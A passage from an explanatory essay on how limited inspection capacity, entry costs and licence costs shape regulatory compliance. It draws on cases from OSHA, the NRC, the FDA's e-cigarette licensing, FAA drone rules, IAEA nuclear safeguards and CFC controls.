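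The list stops working partway down if some firms on it will break the rules whatever happens, because punishing them uses up the agency's capacity. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, calculate how far the threat reaches. If an agency can punish a share *α* of a large population, and a share *q* can't or won't comply, the threat covers a share *α/q* of the list. An agency that can punish 5 percent of firms, in an industry where 10 percent can't or won't comply, will run out of capacity about halfway down. Larger fines don't help much, since the firms in the bottom half run almost no risk of paying them.

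### An experiment on limited enforcement

Chassang and colleagues also tested this on 800 people recruited online in 2020. The participants played in groups of ten. Each began with 100 points and owed all of them in tax, but for 30 seconds could settle for a smaller amount, which rose from 80 points to 92. The experimenters then audited two of the players who hadn't settled and took all 100 points from each. To imitate people who can't comply, they prevented two players in every group from settling.

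When the experimenters chose at random whom to audit, 47.7 percent of the players who were able to settle did so. This rose to 54.4 percent when players knew their place in the queue for audits, and to 59.6 percent when they could also see how many others in the group had settled. It reached 66.6 percent when they could see how many unsettled players were ahead of them. Announcing an order helped, especially when players didn't have to guess what everyone else would do. But the theory for large groups predicts that nearly everyone who can settle will do so, and even in the last case a third of those players didn't.

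The experiment gave less support to the idea of two stable outcomes. Under random audits, most groups had middling rates of settlement rather than dividing into compliant and defiant ones.

However, the results are better evidence about priority lists than about swamping, because the design made two outcomes unlikely from the start. Two players could never settle, so anyone else who held out under random audits had at most a two in three chance of losing 100 points. That is an average loss of at most 67, whereas settling meant losing at least 80. A player who cared only about average winnings would have held out even if everyone else had settled, so full compliance couldn't have sustained itself. The players who did settle were presumably cautious or hadn't worked out the odds.

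The best-known real use of a priority list is Operation Ceasefire, which began in Boston in the mid-1990s. The police promised gangs that they would concentrate on the first gang to commit a murder after a certain date. Chassang and colleagues cite an evaluation, by Chassang and another economist, of similar programmes in dozens of cities. It found a significant effect on homicides. But the police knew who the gangs were and could call their members to a meeting, which a regulator can't do with sellers it hasn't found.

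### Inspectors and the places they inspect

American safety agencies differ enormously in how many places each inspector has to cover.

| Regulated sites | Number of sites | Inspectors | Sites per inspector | Frequency of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | About 55, with 95 reactors | At least two resident at each plant | 0.5 or fewer | Continuing presence |
| Meat and poultry plants | About 6,800 | Roughly 7,500 | About 0.9 | Continuous during slaughter; at least once a shift in processing |
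| Mines | Almost 13,000 | Perhaps 650 to 1,000 | About 13 to 20 | At least twice a year, or four times if underground |
| General workplaces | More than 8 million | About 1,850 | More than 4,300 | Once in 191 years, by a union estimate |

The first row counts only resident inspectors, who work at a single plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also sends specialists from its regional offices. In a press release on changes to reactor inspection, the NRC confirmed that every operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors (NRC, 2026).

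The meat figures are rounded from recent totals of the Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture. A slaughterhouse can't legally operate without an inspector present, and can't sell meat that lacks the government's mark of inspection. The agency can therefore stop production by withdrawing its inspectors. Inspectors visit so often that *K/N* is at least 1, and the basic condition is very easy to meet because the penalty only has to exceed what the plant gains by breaking the rule.

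Federal law sets the number of visits to each mine, so the work grows with the number of mines, though the budget may not. The Mine Safety and Health Administration has been losing staff, and the number of inspectors in the table is a rough estimate. An audit by the Labor Department's inspector general found that the agency had missed nearly 1,600 mandatory inspections between fiscal years 2018 and 2021 while reporting that it had completed nearly all of them, according to the National Law Review's *MSHA Faces Significant Challenges*. At two visits a year to each of 13,000 mines, the law would require more than 100,000 inspections over those four years, so the agency missed perhaps 2 percent. But the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, warns in a report quoted by El Semanario (2026) that there are now too few inspectors to meet the legal requirement.

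The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most other workplaces. The 191-year figure comes from the same AFL-CIO report. The federation's press release, reprinted by Georgetown University's Kalmanovitz Initiative as *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*, also gives a figure of one inspector for every 200,000 workers. OSHA's somewhat older *Commonly Used Statistics* gives one for every 70,000, probably because OSHA includes inspectors who work for state governments and the AFL-CIO counts only federal ones. If so, an average American workplace can expect a visit more often than once in 191 years, but still not within a normal working life.

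The ratio has worsened for decades. According to AFL-CIO figures quoted by Common Dreams, OSHA is responsible for 85 percent more establishments than it was 35 years ago, on a budget 10 percent smaller. ISHN's *Workplace safety news* reports that federal inspectors made 34,696 inspections in fiscal 2024, and that the administration planned for 24,929 in its 2026 budget proposal. Inspections would then fall by 28 percent and, under the basic condition, so would the number of workplaces that OSHA could keep compliant.

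Many employers comply with OSHA's rules, even though by the basic condition the agency should already have lost almost all its influence. In 2025 the maximum federal fine for a serious violation was about $16,500, which comes to $87 a year when spread over 191 years. Even the maximum for a wilful violation, about $165,000, comes to less than $900 a year, and few precautions are that cheap. Yet OSHA reports that deaths at work fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023, though part of the fall must come from the shift from mines and factories to offices. Employers also have reasons other than fines to be careful, such as insurance premiums, unions and concern for their workers' lives.

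The condition is too pessimistic about firms that have something else to lose. It probably works best for a seller with no reputation, no insurer and no plans to stay in business. Scholz argues in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* that firms cooperate with a regulator partly because they care about how it will treat them next time. This gives a reactor operator, which will see its inspectors again tomorrow, more reason to cooperate than a roofing contractor that may never meet one.

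### The NRC's two jobs

The NRC has a small number of licence holders for reactors and a large number for the radioactive materials that hospitals, universities and factories use.

The NRC oversaw 95 reactors in the United States when it assessed their performance in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says 90 were in the highest performance category and the other five had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve. Even reactors in the highest category get thousands of hours of inspection.

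The NRC is now reducing those hours. Changes it adopted in 2025 and 2026 cut routine inspection by 38 percent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, which points to 25 years of improving performance and to inspections that took a lot of time and found very little. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that the commission dropped five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moved their most important parts into other procedures. The NRC announced in April 2026 that security inspections will use about half the previous resources.

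Rarely finding anything is weak evidence that an inspection is unnecessary, because inspectors would also find nothing if the threat of inspection deterred every violation. Still, the NRC could cut inspections a lot before deterrence failed, because an operator would struggle to deceive two inspectors who work at the plant. The more likely danger is that inspectors with less time will miss an honest mistake. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signatories question whether the NRC has properly assessed the combined effect of all its current reforms on safety. The number of reactors may also grow. *Nuclear Power*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that the NRC expects a big increase in licence applications for advanced reactors.

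There are far more materials licences, around 17,000 nationally, and the NRC has handed most of them to state governments. Indiana took over about 213 in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026).

 

Indiana officials now license and inspect users of radioactive material within the state and enforce the rules, and the NRC reviews their work from time to time. An inspectorate with 213 licences can get to know the people who hold them. But a country with 41 state programmes depends on all of them being careful, because radioactive material can cross state lines.

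Some of these materials could be used in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so GAO has used undercover investigators to test the controls. In 2007 it reported that the NRC had given them a licence they should not have had. In 2016 it reported three more attempts. Regulators stopped two and let the third through. In 2022 it reported that two suppliers had sold its investigators radioactive material, which went back to the sellers.

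A few tests can't tell us how often the controls fail, but the same thing is hard to imagine with a reactor, because the NRC spends years with each applicant and would notice if the company weren't real. Giving materials applicants even a little more attention takes a lot of staff time because there are so many of them. One extra day of checking per licence each year would take 95 working days for the 95 reactors but 17,000 for the 17,000 materials licences, which is about 75 people working full time.

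### What a rare inspection achieves

Inspectors tend to go where accidents happen, so the workplaces they visit often look more dangerous than those they don't. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections in high-injury industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (*Science*, 2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but didn't.

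Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The three economists estimated that each inspection saved about $355,000 over five years. They found no sign that inspection reduced employment or sales or drove firms out of business.

This is strong evidence that a visit does some good even when the next one may be decades away. But a modest improvement at each inspected workplace has little effect overall if visits are rare. If an agency inspects 1 percent of workplaces a year and the effect of each visit lasts five years, about 5 percent of workplaces are safer at any given time, and total injuries fall by about half a percent.

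The study also measures what happens after a visit, whereas the basic condition concerns firms that behave because they fear one. If that fear also made the uninspected workplaces safer, the study understates the value of having inspectors. Johnson found evidence of such an effect in *Regulation by Shaming*, a 2020 paper on OSHA's practice of issuing press releases about large fines. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at similar workplaces nearby by the same amount as 210 further inspections. Employers who read about a neighbour's fine apparently don't estimate their own chance of a visit very carefully.

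### When the number of firms misleads

A regulator with only a few firms to watch may still have many sites to inspect. Dollar General, an American discount retailer, has about 20,000 stores. For years, OSHA inspectors found blocked exits and other hazards in one store after another, and each fine did little to make the other stores safer. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $12 million and to correct such hazards across the whole chain, generally within 48 hours. Having one head office to negotiate with helps regulators of large companies, but they still have to find out what happens at the branches.

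A firm's products can also add to an inspectorate's work. A firm that sells 50 models, or changes one model every week, may need more attention than 50 firms that each sell something simple and never change it. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA can examine a design once and apply the result to thousands of aircraft. The number of separate things an inspector has to examine is therefore a better measure of the workload than the number of firms.

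An agency can also get more firms to comply with the same number of inspections by choosing which firms to inspect. In the first example, 1,000 inspections spread over 40,000 firms deterred nobody, because each firm had only a 1 in 40 chance of a visit. If the agency announces that it will inspect only the 20,000 most dangerous firms, each of those has a 1 in 20 chance and will comply. The other 20,000 will not, but they would not have complied under random inspection either.

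OSHA similarly concentrates on industries such as construction, manufacturing and warehousing, and in fiscal 2024 it carried out 17,170 planned inspections, about as many as it made in response to complaints, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025). If 2 percent of the 8 million worksites accounted for most of the danger, OSHA's planned inspections could reach each of those 160,000 sites about once every nine years.

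Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied a federal programme that chose some inspections at random in their 2023 paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. Winston Harrington showed in his 1988 paper, *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, that an agency can get more compliance from the same budget by inspecting past violators more often and letting them earn lighter treatment again.

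All of these methods work from records. OSHA has injury records for many large employers, but it knows much less about a roofing crew that formed last month and will break up when the job is done.

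## How the cost of entry decides who stays inside the rules

A roofing crew can form in a week because it needs little more than ladders and a van. A firm's *entry cost* is what it must spend before it can sell its first unit, and the part it can't recover on leaving the industry is *sunk*. The roofers could sell the van, so they sink very little. A company that builds a factory for one model of wing sinks most of what the factory cost. This matters to regulators because entry cost limits how many firms an industry has and affects how much each firm would lose if it were shut down.

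### Why expensive industries have few firms

Firms keep entering a market as long as each newcomer expects to earn back its entry cost. Each new firm makes this harder for the next, because more sellers share the same customers and compete prices down. Entry stops when one more firm would lose money, so a market that is expensive to enter ends up with fewer firms.

Economists usually quantify this with a model of Cournot competition, named after the French mathematician who proposed it in 1838. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given. Suppose customers will spend a total of *S* over the product's life, whatever its price, and *N* identical firms share the market, so each has revenue of *S/N*. A firm with a large market share has a reason to limit production, since selling more would lower the price of everything it already sells. Prices therefore stay further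 above cost when there are few firms. The share of revenue left after production costs is 1/*N*, so each firm keeps a third of its revenue if there are three firms and 1 percent if there are 100. Each firm therefore earns *S/N* × 1/*N*, or *S/N*², before paying its entry cost *f*.

Entry stops when *S/N*² has fallen to *f*, which gives

*N* = √(*S/f*)

A market therefore has to become four times as large to support twice as many firms. The economist John Sutton started from this model in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) and showed that in some industries the number of firms hardly grows with the market. This is because firms in a larger market spend more on research or advertising to outdo each other, which raises the cost of competing.

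The formula gives the largest number of firms that can cover their costs. *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium*, a theoretical paper, finds that an industry can also settle at a much smaller number if firms can recover their fixed costs when they leave. The larger the sunk share of those costs, the less the number of firms can fall below the maximum.

### Adding the cost of a licence

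Now suppose every firm also needs a safety licence that costs *L*, mostly for tests and evidence rather than official fees. The number of firms falls to √(*S*/(*f* + *L*)). The effect depends on the size of *L* relative to *f*. In the table, customers spend $100 billion and a licence costs $1 billion.

| | Entry costs $10 billion | Entry costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Firms without licensing | 3 | 316 |
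| Firms if all must buy a licence | 3 | 9 |
| Result for one more firm, with a licence | Loses $4.75 billion | Loses $1 million |
| Result for one more firm, without a licence | Loses $3.75 billion | Gains $999 million |

The last two rows show who has a motive to sell illegally. In the expensive industry, a fourth firm would lose billions even if it operated without a licence, so the regulator needn't worry about it. In the cheap industry, a tenth firm would lose money if it paid for a licence but make almost a billion dollars if it operated without one. More than 300 firms that could have covered their costs before licensing are in a similar position.

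The tenth firm would also hurt the nine that obeyed the law. Each of them would go from making $234 million after all its costs to losing $1 million. They would probably carry on, because they have already paid for their licences, but they would have little reason to pay for one for their next product.

All this assumes that customers don't mind buying from an unlicensed seller. It also leaves out punishment. The basic condition for inspections applies here too, with the cost of the licence as the saving, so a firm that could afford a licence gains by evading the rules when

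*L* > chance of punishment × penalty

A firm that can't afford a licence can also leave the market, so it will evade the rules only if it also expects to earn more than the expected penalty. Earnings can easily exceed that penalty in an industry that is cheap to enter. A firm that cost $1 million to set up may not have much more than that for a court to take, while the licence costs $1 billion.

The example is extreme on purpose. If the licence cost $10 million instead of $1 billion, the cheap industry could support 95 firms, and firms would have far less reason to evade licensing.

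### Sunk assets as a hostage

The three large firms would also save $1 billion each by skipping the licence, but a regulator can find them easily and has something to threaten them with.

Klein and Leffler (1981) argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that firms keep promises about quality without a court forcing them to, as long as the future profits they would lose by cheating are worth more than what they would gain. The price must therefore be somewhat above the costs a firm could avoid by closing, or the firm would have nothing to lose. Their argument also helps explain why firms invest in assets that are useless to anyone else.

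In their theory, customers punish a cheat by buying elsewhere. A regulator can punish it faster by revoking its licence, even when customers haven't noticed the problem. Suppose a firm earns $1 billion a year above the costs it could avoid by closing. At an interest rate of 10 percent, losing its licence for good would cost it about $10 billion. If leaving out a safety measure would save it $100 million once, any chance of revocation above 1 percent is enough to deter it. But if a firm can reopen under a new name for $5,000 and saves $10,000 by leaving out the same kind of measure, even certain closure won't deter it.

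The free-entry model suggests that a firm that has just entered has future profits worth roughly *f* at stake, because firms enter until expected profits only just repay their entry cost. That is about $10 billion in one of the industries in the table and about $1 million in the other.

An expensive licence gives a firm more to lose if it is revoked, because a firm that has paid $1 billion for one expects to earn the money back. A high price can therefore make licensed firms more careful, but it can also drive other firms to operate outside the rules.

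Money already spent doesn't by itself deter a company from breaking the rules, though. A company that has a $10 billion factory but makes a product nobody wants has few future profits to protect, and may take risks that a healthy competitor wouldn't.

### Moving the danger to a smaller firm

A large firm can protect its assets by paying a small firm to do its dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. The delay gives a firm plenty of time to move the work elsewhere before anyone sues. They examined small firms' entry across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts and legislatures were changing the rules on liability. They linked the change to a substantially different rate of entry by small corporations in risky sectors, and concluded that large firms might be handing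 off their hazards on a significant scale.

Small firms could also have entered those sectors because prices had risen. If liability raises large firms' costs and they charge more as a result, the business becomes more attractive to newcomers, whether or not they plan to dodge lawsuits. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compared toxic releases under different American state laws, gives the theory mixed support. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number didn't necessarily grow.

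The motive is clearer with tankers. In 1990 the Oil Pollution Act effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in American waters. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) collected the industry's reactions. Shell and Elf said they would cut back shipments to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to take ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, along with the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers in the American trade in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. The Act can't explain most of that rise, because it took effect only near the end of the period, but owners clearly knew how to use single-ship companies.

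In one model, small firms have an advantage in a hazardous industry unless large firms can produce goods or prevent accidents more cheaply. In the same model, a firm that might go bankrupt after an accident does best to pay out its profits as dividends immediately, because victims could claim any money left in the company.

### E-cigarettes and new drugs

New medicines and e-cigarettes are useful to compare because the FDA licenses both, although through different centres and under different laws.

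The FDA approved just under 50 novel drugs in 2025, out of not many more applications. In fiscal 2026 it charged about $4.7 million to review an application with clinical data, a small part of the cost of developing a drug. Most estimates put that cost between several hundred million dollars and more than $2 billion, including spending on failed drugs.

An e-cigarette heats a nicotine liquid into a vapour, and a seller can start a brand by ordering finished devices from a contract manufacturer in China. Selling them legally is much harder, because the maker has to show that its product benefits public health. In practice, this means showing that it helps adults to quit or switch from cigarettes and doesn't attract teenagers (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). For the menthol version of the JUUL2, which the FDA authorised in August 2026, the evidence included the share of smokers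 who had given up cigarettes completely after six weeks (between 28.4 and 49.3 percent). A small brand may not be able to pay for studies like that. The FDA had certified that its 2021 rule on applications would not seriously affect small businesses, but a court has since called that statement "facially false", according to Haynes, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026, *FDA Proposes Foreign Manufacturing Establishment Registration and Product Listing Requirements*).

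Companies applied to sell about 26.6 million e-cigarette products between October 2019 and September 2025, according to the FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics*. The agency authorised 39 of them, denied about 1.5 million, and turned most of the others away before a full review. By the end of August 2026, the number authorised had reached 48. Because one company submitted more than 17 million of the 26.6 million products, the ratio of authorisations to applications is a poor measure of strictness, especially as the FDA charges nothing to review an e-cigarette.

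Most e-cigarettes Americans buy are not on that list. Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026), in *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, matched the FDA's list to the products scanned at the till in convenience stores, supermarkets and similar shops. Unauthorised products made up 69.4 percent of sales by value, and 97.6 percent for disposable devices. The true share may be higher, because the data exclude vape shops and online sellers. It could also be lower, because makers can change the label of an authorised product without telling the public, which makes the product hard to match to the list.

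I know of no category of prescription medicine with a comparable problem.

When the FDA began a campaign against unapproved prescription drugs in 2006, it estimated that they made up roughly 2 percent of prescriptions. Many were old medicines that had been sold since before the modern approval rules.

### What else could explain the gap

Entry cost can't be the whole explanation, because much of the cost of entering the drug industry is the cost of getting the licence. Many drugs are cheap to make once invented, but the clinical trials are expensive. Under the evasion condition, drug companies should be tempted to skip the trials, but they mostly don't, because patients get drugs through doctors, pharmacists and insurers, and few of these will prescribe, dispense or cover an unapproved drug. People can buy e-cigarettes directly from a shop, with no similar check.

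Unapproved medicines spread where those gatekeepers are weaker. During the shortage of semaglutide, the weight-loss drug in Wegovy, American pharmacies could legally make versions of it from ingredients they bought, and online clinics sold them to patients who paid out of pocket. Some sellers kept offering modified versions after the FDA declared the shortage over in February 2025.

Timing also matters. A new drug is normally not on sale when its maker applies for approval, but thousands of e-cigarette products were already in shops when the FDA gained authority over them in 2016. The FDA was therefore trying to license a crowded market from the start, which is when swamping is most likely.

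Flavours may matter even more. In the figures from Schoute and colleagues, authorised products had 93.1 percent of sales of tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, which are no harder to make than any other kind. They had none of the sales of fruit, sweet and similar flavours, because the FDA had not authorised any, so the licensing requirement was in effect a ban on those flavours. The agency authorised its first fruit flavours only in May 2026, from Glas, whose devices the user has to unlock. Menthol fits this explanation less well, since the FDA had authorised some menthol products and unauthorised ones still had 73.9 percent of menthol sales.

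Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the FDA was entitled to be so strict. It had required makers of flavoured products to show that their products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the way the agency had imposed that test (Keller and Heckman, *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials*), while the Ninth Circuit upheld it (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban Of E-Liquid Maker's Flavored Products*, 2026).

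Some unauthorised sellers are large companies. Unauthorised disposables made up about 41 percent of all sales in the scanner data and came from 4,186 barcodes. Unauthorised refills for reusable devices made up another 28 percent but came from only 117 barcodes, and large companies sell many of them. Reynolds, for example, kept selling menthol refills for its Vuse Alto while it fought the FDA's refusal to authorise them in court. Cheap entry explains the thousands of disposables well, but it doesn't explain why a large tobacco company sells unauthorised refills.

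Imports make the disposables harder to control. American tobacco factories have to register with the FDA, and foreign ones don't. *Establishment Registration and Product Listing for Tobacco Products* estimates that about 900 registered domestic establishments and 3,253 foreign establishments supply the country, counting all tobacco products. The FDA has sent more than 700 warning letters about unauthorised products, only 17 of them to foreign firms. But foreign manufacture alone doesn't make an industry unmanageable, since many medicines are also made abroad, in factories that do have to register.

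Enforcement has also been thin. The Justice Department took 88 actions over illegal e-cigarettes between 2022 and 2025, and about 50 of those added online sellers to a list of unauthorised businesses, according to HealthDay's *Crackdown on Vapes Falling Short, Report Finds* (2026). GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) puts the number of e-cigarette types available to Americans in the meantime at more than 6,000. A larger budget would help, but the number of targets depends partly on how cheaply sellers can replace seized products.

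Altria (2026), the tobacco company behind Marlboro, argues in a lawsuit that the FDA created a backlog it couldn't clear, which kept lawful products off the market while unauthorised imports sold in vast quantities. Altria has an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint matches what happens to the nine licensed firms in the model when a tenth enters the market without a licence.

### Airliners and drones

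The FAA faces a similar contrast between airliners and drones. U.S. airlines fly roughly 7,000 aircraft, and the agency knows about all of them. A usable drone costs a few hundred dollars, and the FAA's drone register had more than 800,000 entries in 2025. The register undercounts drones because a hobbyist registers once and can then fly any number of them. GAO (2026) reports that the FAA considers drones the fastest-growing part of American aviation.

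The FAA requires a type certificate for airliners but not for ordinary camera drones. Instead, it asks drone owners to register, tests people who fly for business, and requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location by radio. The FAA calls this broadcast system, Remote ID, a digital licence plate.

Remote ID, which works like a licence plate for drones, is of little use if the police can't read it. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the state, local and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had limited resources to help them. GAO's *Drones Take Flight, So Do Concerns About Safety* reports that finding the operator is one of the biggest problems for police who respond to a drone, and that they may lack the equipment to pick up the signal. But by January 2026, GAO confirmed, the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up a drone's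 registration. A law of December 2025 also gave some federal agencies wider powers to act against threatening drones.

The FAA doesn't appear to publish a compliance rate for Remote ID, and measuring one would be difficult because a broadcast receiver can count only the drones that comply.

Differences in danger explain part of this contrast. A small drone that crashes can't kill 200 people, so it would make little sense to spend five years certifying one. Congress also limited the FAA's power. A 2012 law barred the agency from making rules for model aircraft, so a court struck down the registration of hobby drones in 2017, though Congress restored it a few months later. The regulator's main difficulty is with operators, who can enter for the price of a drone, and not with the number of makers. One Chinese company, DJI, has long made most of the drones that Americans fly.

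### Cheaper ways to regulate

When an expensive licence drives small firms outside the rules, regulators can require less of them. The FAA, for example, doesn't make hobbyists register drones that weigh less than 250 grams. This saves it from registering many toys, but it also encourages manufacturers to design drones just under the limit, and DJI sells popular models that weigh 249 grams. An exemption by size is safest when harm grows with size, as it roughly does with falling objects. It works badly where a small firm can do as much damage as a large one, because it gives large firms another reason to pass their dangerous work to small ones.

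Registration keeps everyone in the system at a low price. A drone hobbyist pays $5 to register for three years, and the FAA has long advertised civil penalties of up to $27,500 for not registering. By the evasion condition, a 1 in 5,500 chance of the full fine is enough to make registering worthwhile. In June 2026 the FDA proposed to make foreign tobacco factories register too. It estimates that the rule would cost $15.6 million a year, nearly all of which would fall on the FDA, mainly for inspections. The factories would pay about $370,000 a year in total, or a little over $100 each.

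A factory that makes illegal products has a reason to stay off a register even if registering is cheap. The FDA hopes that a register would let customs officers check shipments against a list of known factories before the goods arrive. At present, importers whose goods are seized can try another port or use a new name. A register also has to be easy to read, and the FDA's already contains about 22 million product listings, many for products it has never authorised.

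The agency has also made it easier to stay partly inside the rules. Since May 2026 it has generally not prioritized enforcement against products whose applications have passed its early checks and are awaiting a decision, as Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS* (2026) explains (ENDS are electronic nicotine delivery systems). This lets officials concentrate on sellers who never made a serious application, but it also means people can buy these products before the agency has decided whether to allow them.

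Importers and retailers are often better enforcement targets than manufacturers because they are in the country and may have more to lose. Customs officers seized more than 18 million e-cigarettes, worth over $175 million, in an operation that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids welcomed in May (*U.S. Government's Seizure of More than 18 million Illegal E-Cigarettes*, 2026). The FDA has also warned 24 importers and customs filers in writing that false declarations are a federal crime, according to CSP Daily News' *FDA's Center for Tobacco Products Steps Up Enforcement Efforts*.

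A convenience store that sells cigarettes, beer and lottery tickets depends on several licences, and its owner would be foolish to risk them for one brand of vape. But the owner has to know which brands are legal. The Hawaii Attorney General's *Update from FDA regarding additional authorized tobacco products* (2026) named four newly authorised Glas products for the state's tobacco sellers and warned them that the authorisation didn't cover the company's other products. NACS, the convenience stores' trade association, complains in its *Letter to FDA on Illicit Nicotine Products* that the FDA doesn't identify the products it has denied, so shopkeepers can't tell which ones to take off the shelves.

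## Materials that can be counted and knowledge that can be copied

Importers and shops are useful targets for the FDA because there are far fewer of them than people who vape. In some industries, a regulator can go further up the supply chain to a stage with only a handful of firms. A *chokepoint* is an input or stage with so few suppliers that controlling them affects the whole industry. The regulator can apply the rule to those suppliers and leave most users alone.

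Suppose 10,000 workshops use a dangerous chemical that five factories make, and the agency can afford 50 inspections a year. If it inspects workshops, each has a 1 in 200 chance of a visit. If it inspects factories, each gets ten visits a year. A factory may gain much more from secretly selling to anyone who asks than a workshop would from breaking the rules, so the penalty for the factory has to be larger, but a factory usually also has more to lose.

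This works only if the input meets four conditions. Users must need it, or they will do without. It must be scarce, meaning that few firms can supply it and a new supplier would need a lot of time or money to start. Inspectors must be able to detect it by its weight, its radiation or some other trace. It must also be hard to substitute, because the price of the best substitute limits how much a control can raise users' costs. If a batch of the product needs $10 worth of the controlled input, and a different input would do the same job for $25, even a perfect control can't raise a user's costs by more than $15 a batch.

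Licensing is also easier when suppliers can tell harmless customers from dangerous ones. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for weapons-grade uranium, but millions of people buy cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, which can also be used to make methamphetamine.

### Uranium and plutonium

Getting the explosive material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, according to a textbook excerpt in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Weapons deployed today use highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can sustain a chain reaction. Neither occurs in nature in a usable form, so a country has to enrich uranium in a specialised plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and then separate it from the spent fuel.

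The IAEA uses a system called safeguards to check that countries don't divert these materials from peaceful uses. The system's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for material lost in the process. The agency also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect that this amount is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
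|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors take the stock of material at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference is the "material unaccounted for". At a power station this mostly means counting fuel assemblies. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, measurement error becomes a serious problem. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the count could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had stolen any. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

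In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. So few sites handle nuclear material that an international agency with a modest budget can monitor them.

But accounting covers only the material that a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site where they had regularly inspected other buildings. The IAEA has concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and that some of the work used undeclared material. The agency can't say whether that material is still outside its control.

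After Iraq, the IAEA developed an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for undeclared activity. With enough evidence, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. According to a recent European Union statement, the agency has done so for 75 states and is still evaluating another 63 that have the protocol in force.

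Detecting a violation also doesn't stop it. In 1992 the IAEA analyzed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused further access to suspect sites, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran is the current example. Its last known stock includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025 that a check was overdue. By November 2026, inspectors had not verified the stock since the American and Israeli bombing of June 2025, and Iran was refusing to discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day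 before the bombing began. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and BlueDot Impact's compilation notes that only three of those acquired them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Control of fissile material is only part of the reason. Dozens of countries could build a bomb and have chosen not to, often because an ally with nuclear weapons protects them.

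### A few makers of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, damage the ozone layer. When governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, tens of millions of households owned products containing CFCs, but only five companies made the gases in the United States. One of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

The Protocol therefore limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs rather than regulating refrigerator owners. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from the records of a few factories and its customs service. Rich countries had to phase CFCs out by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with small exemptions. The Protocol also restricts trade with countries that don't join, which made staying out expensive, much as lacking FAA or EASA approval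 makes an airliner hard to export.

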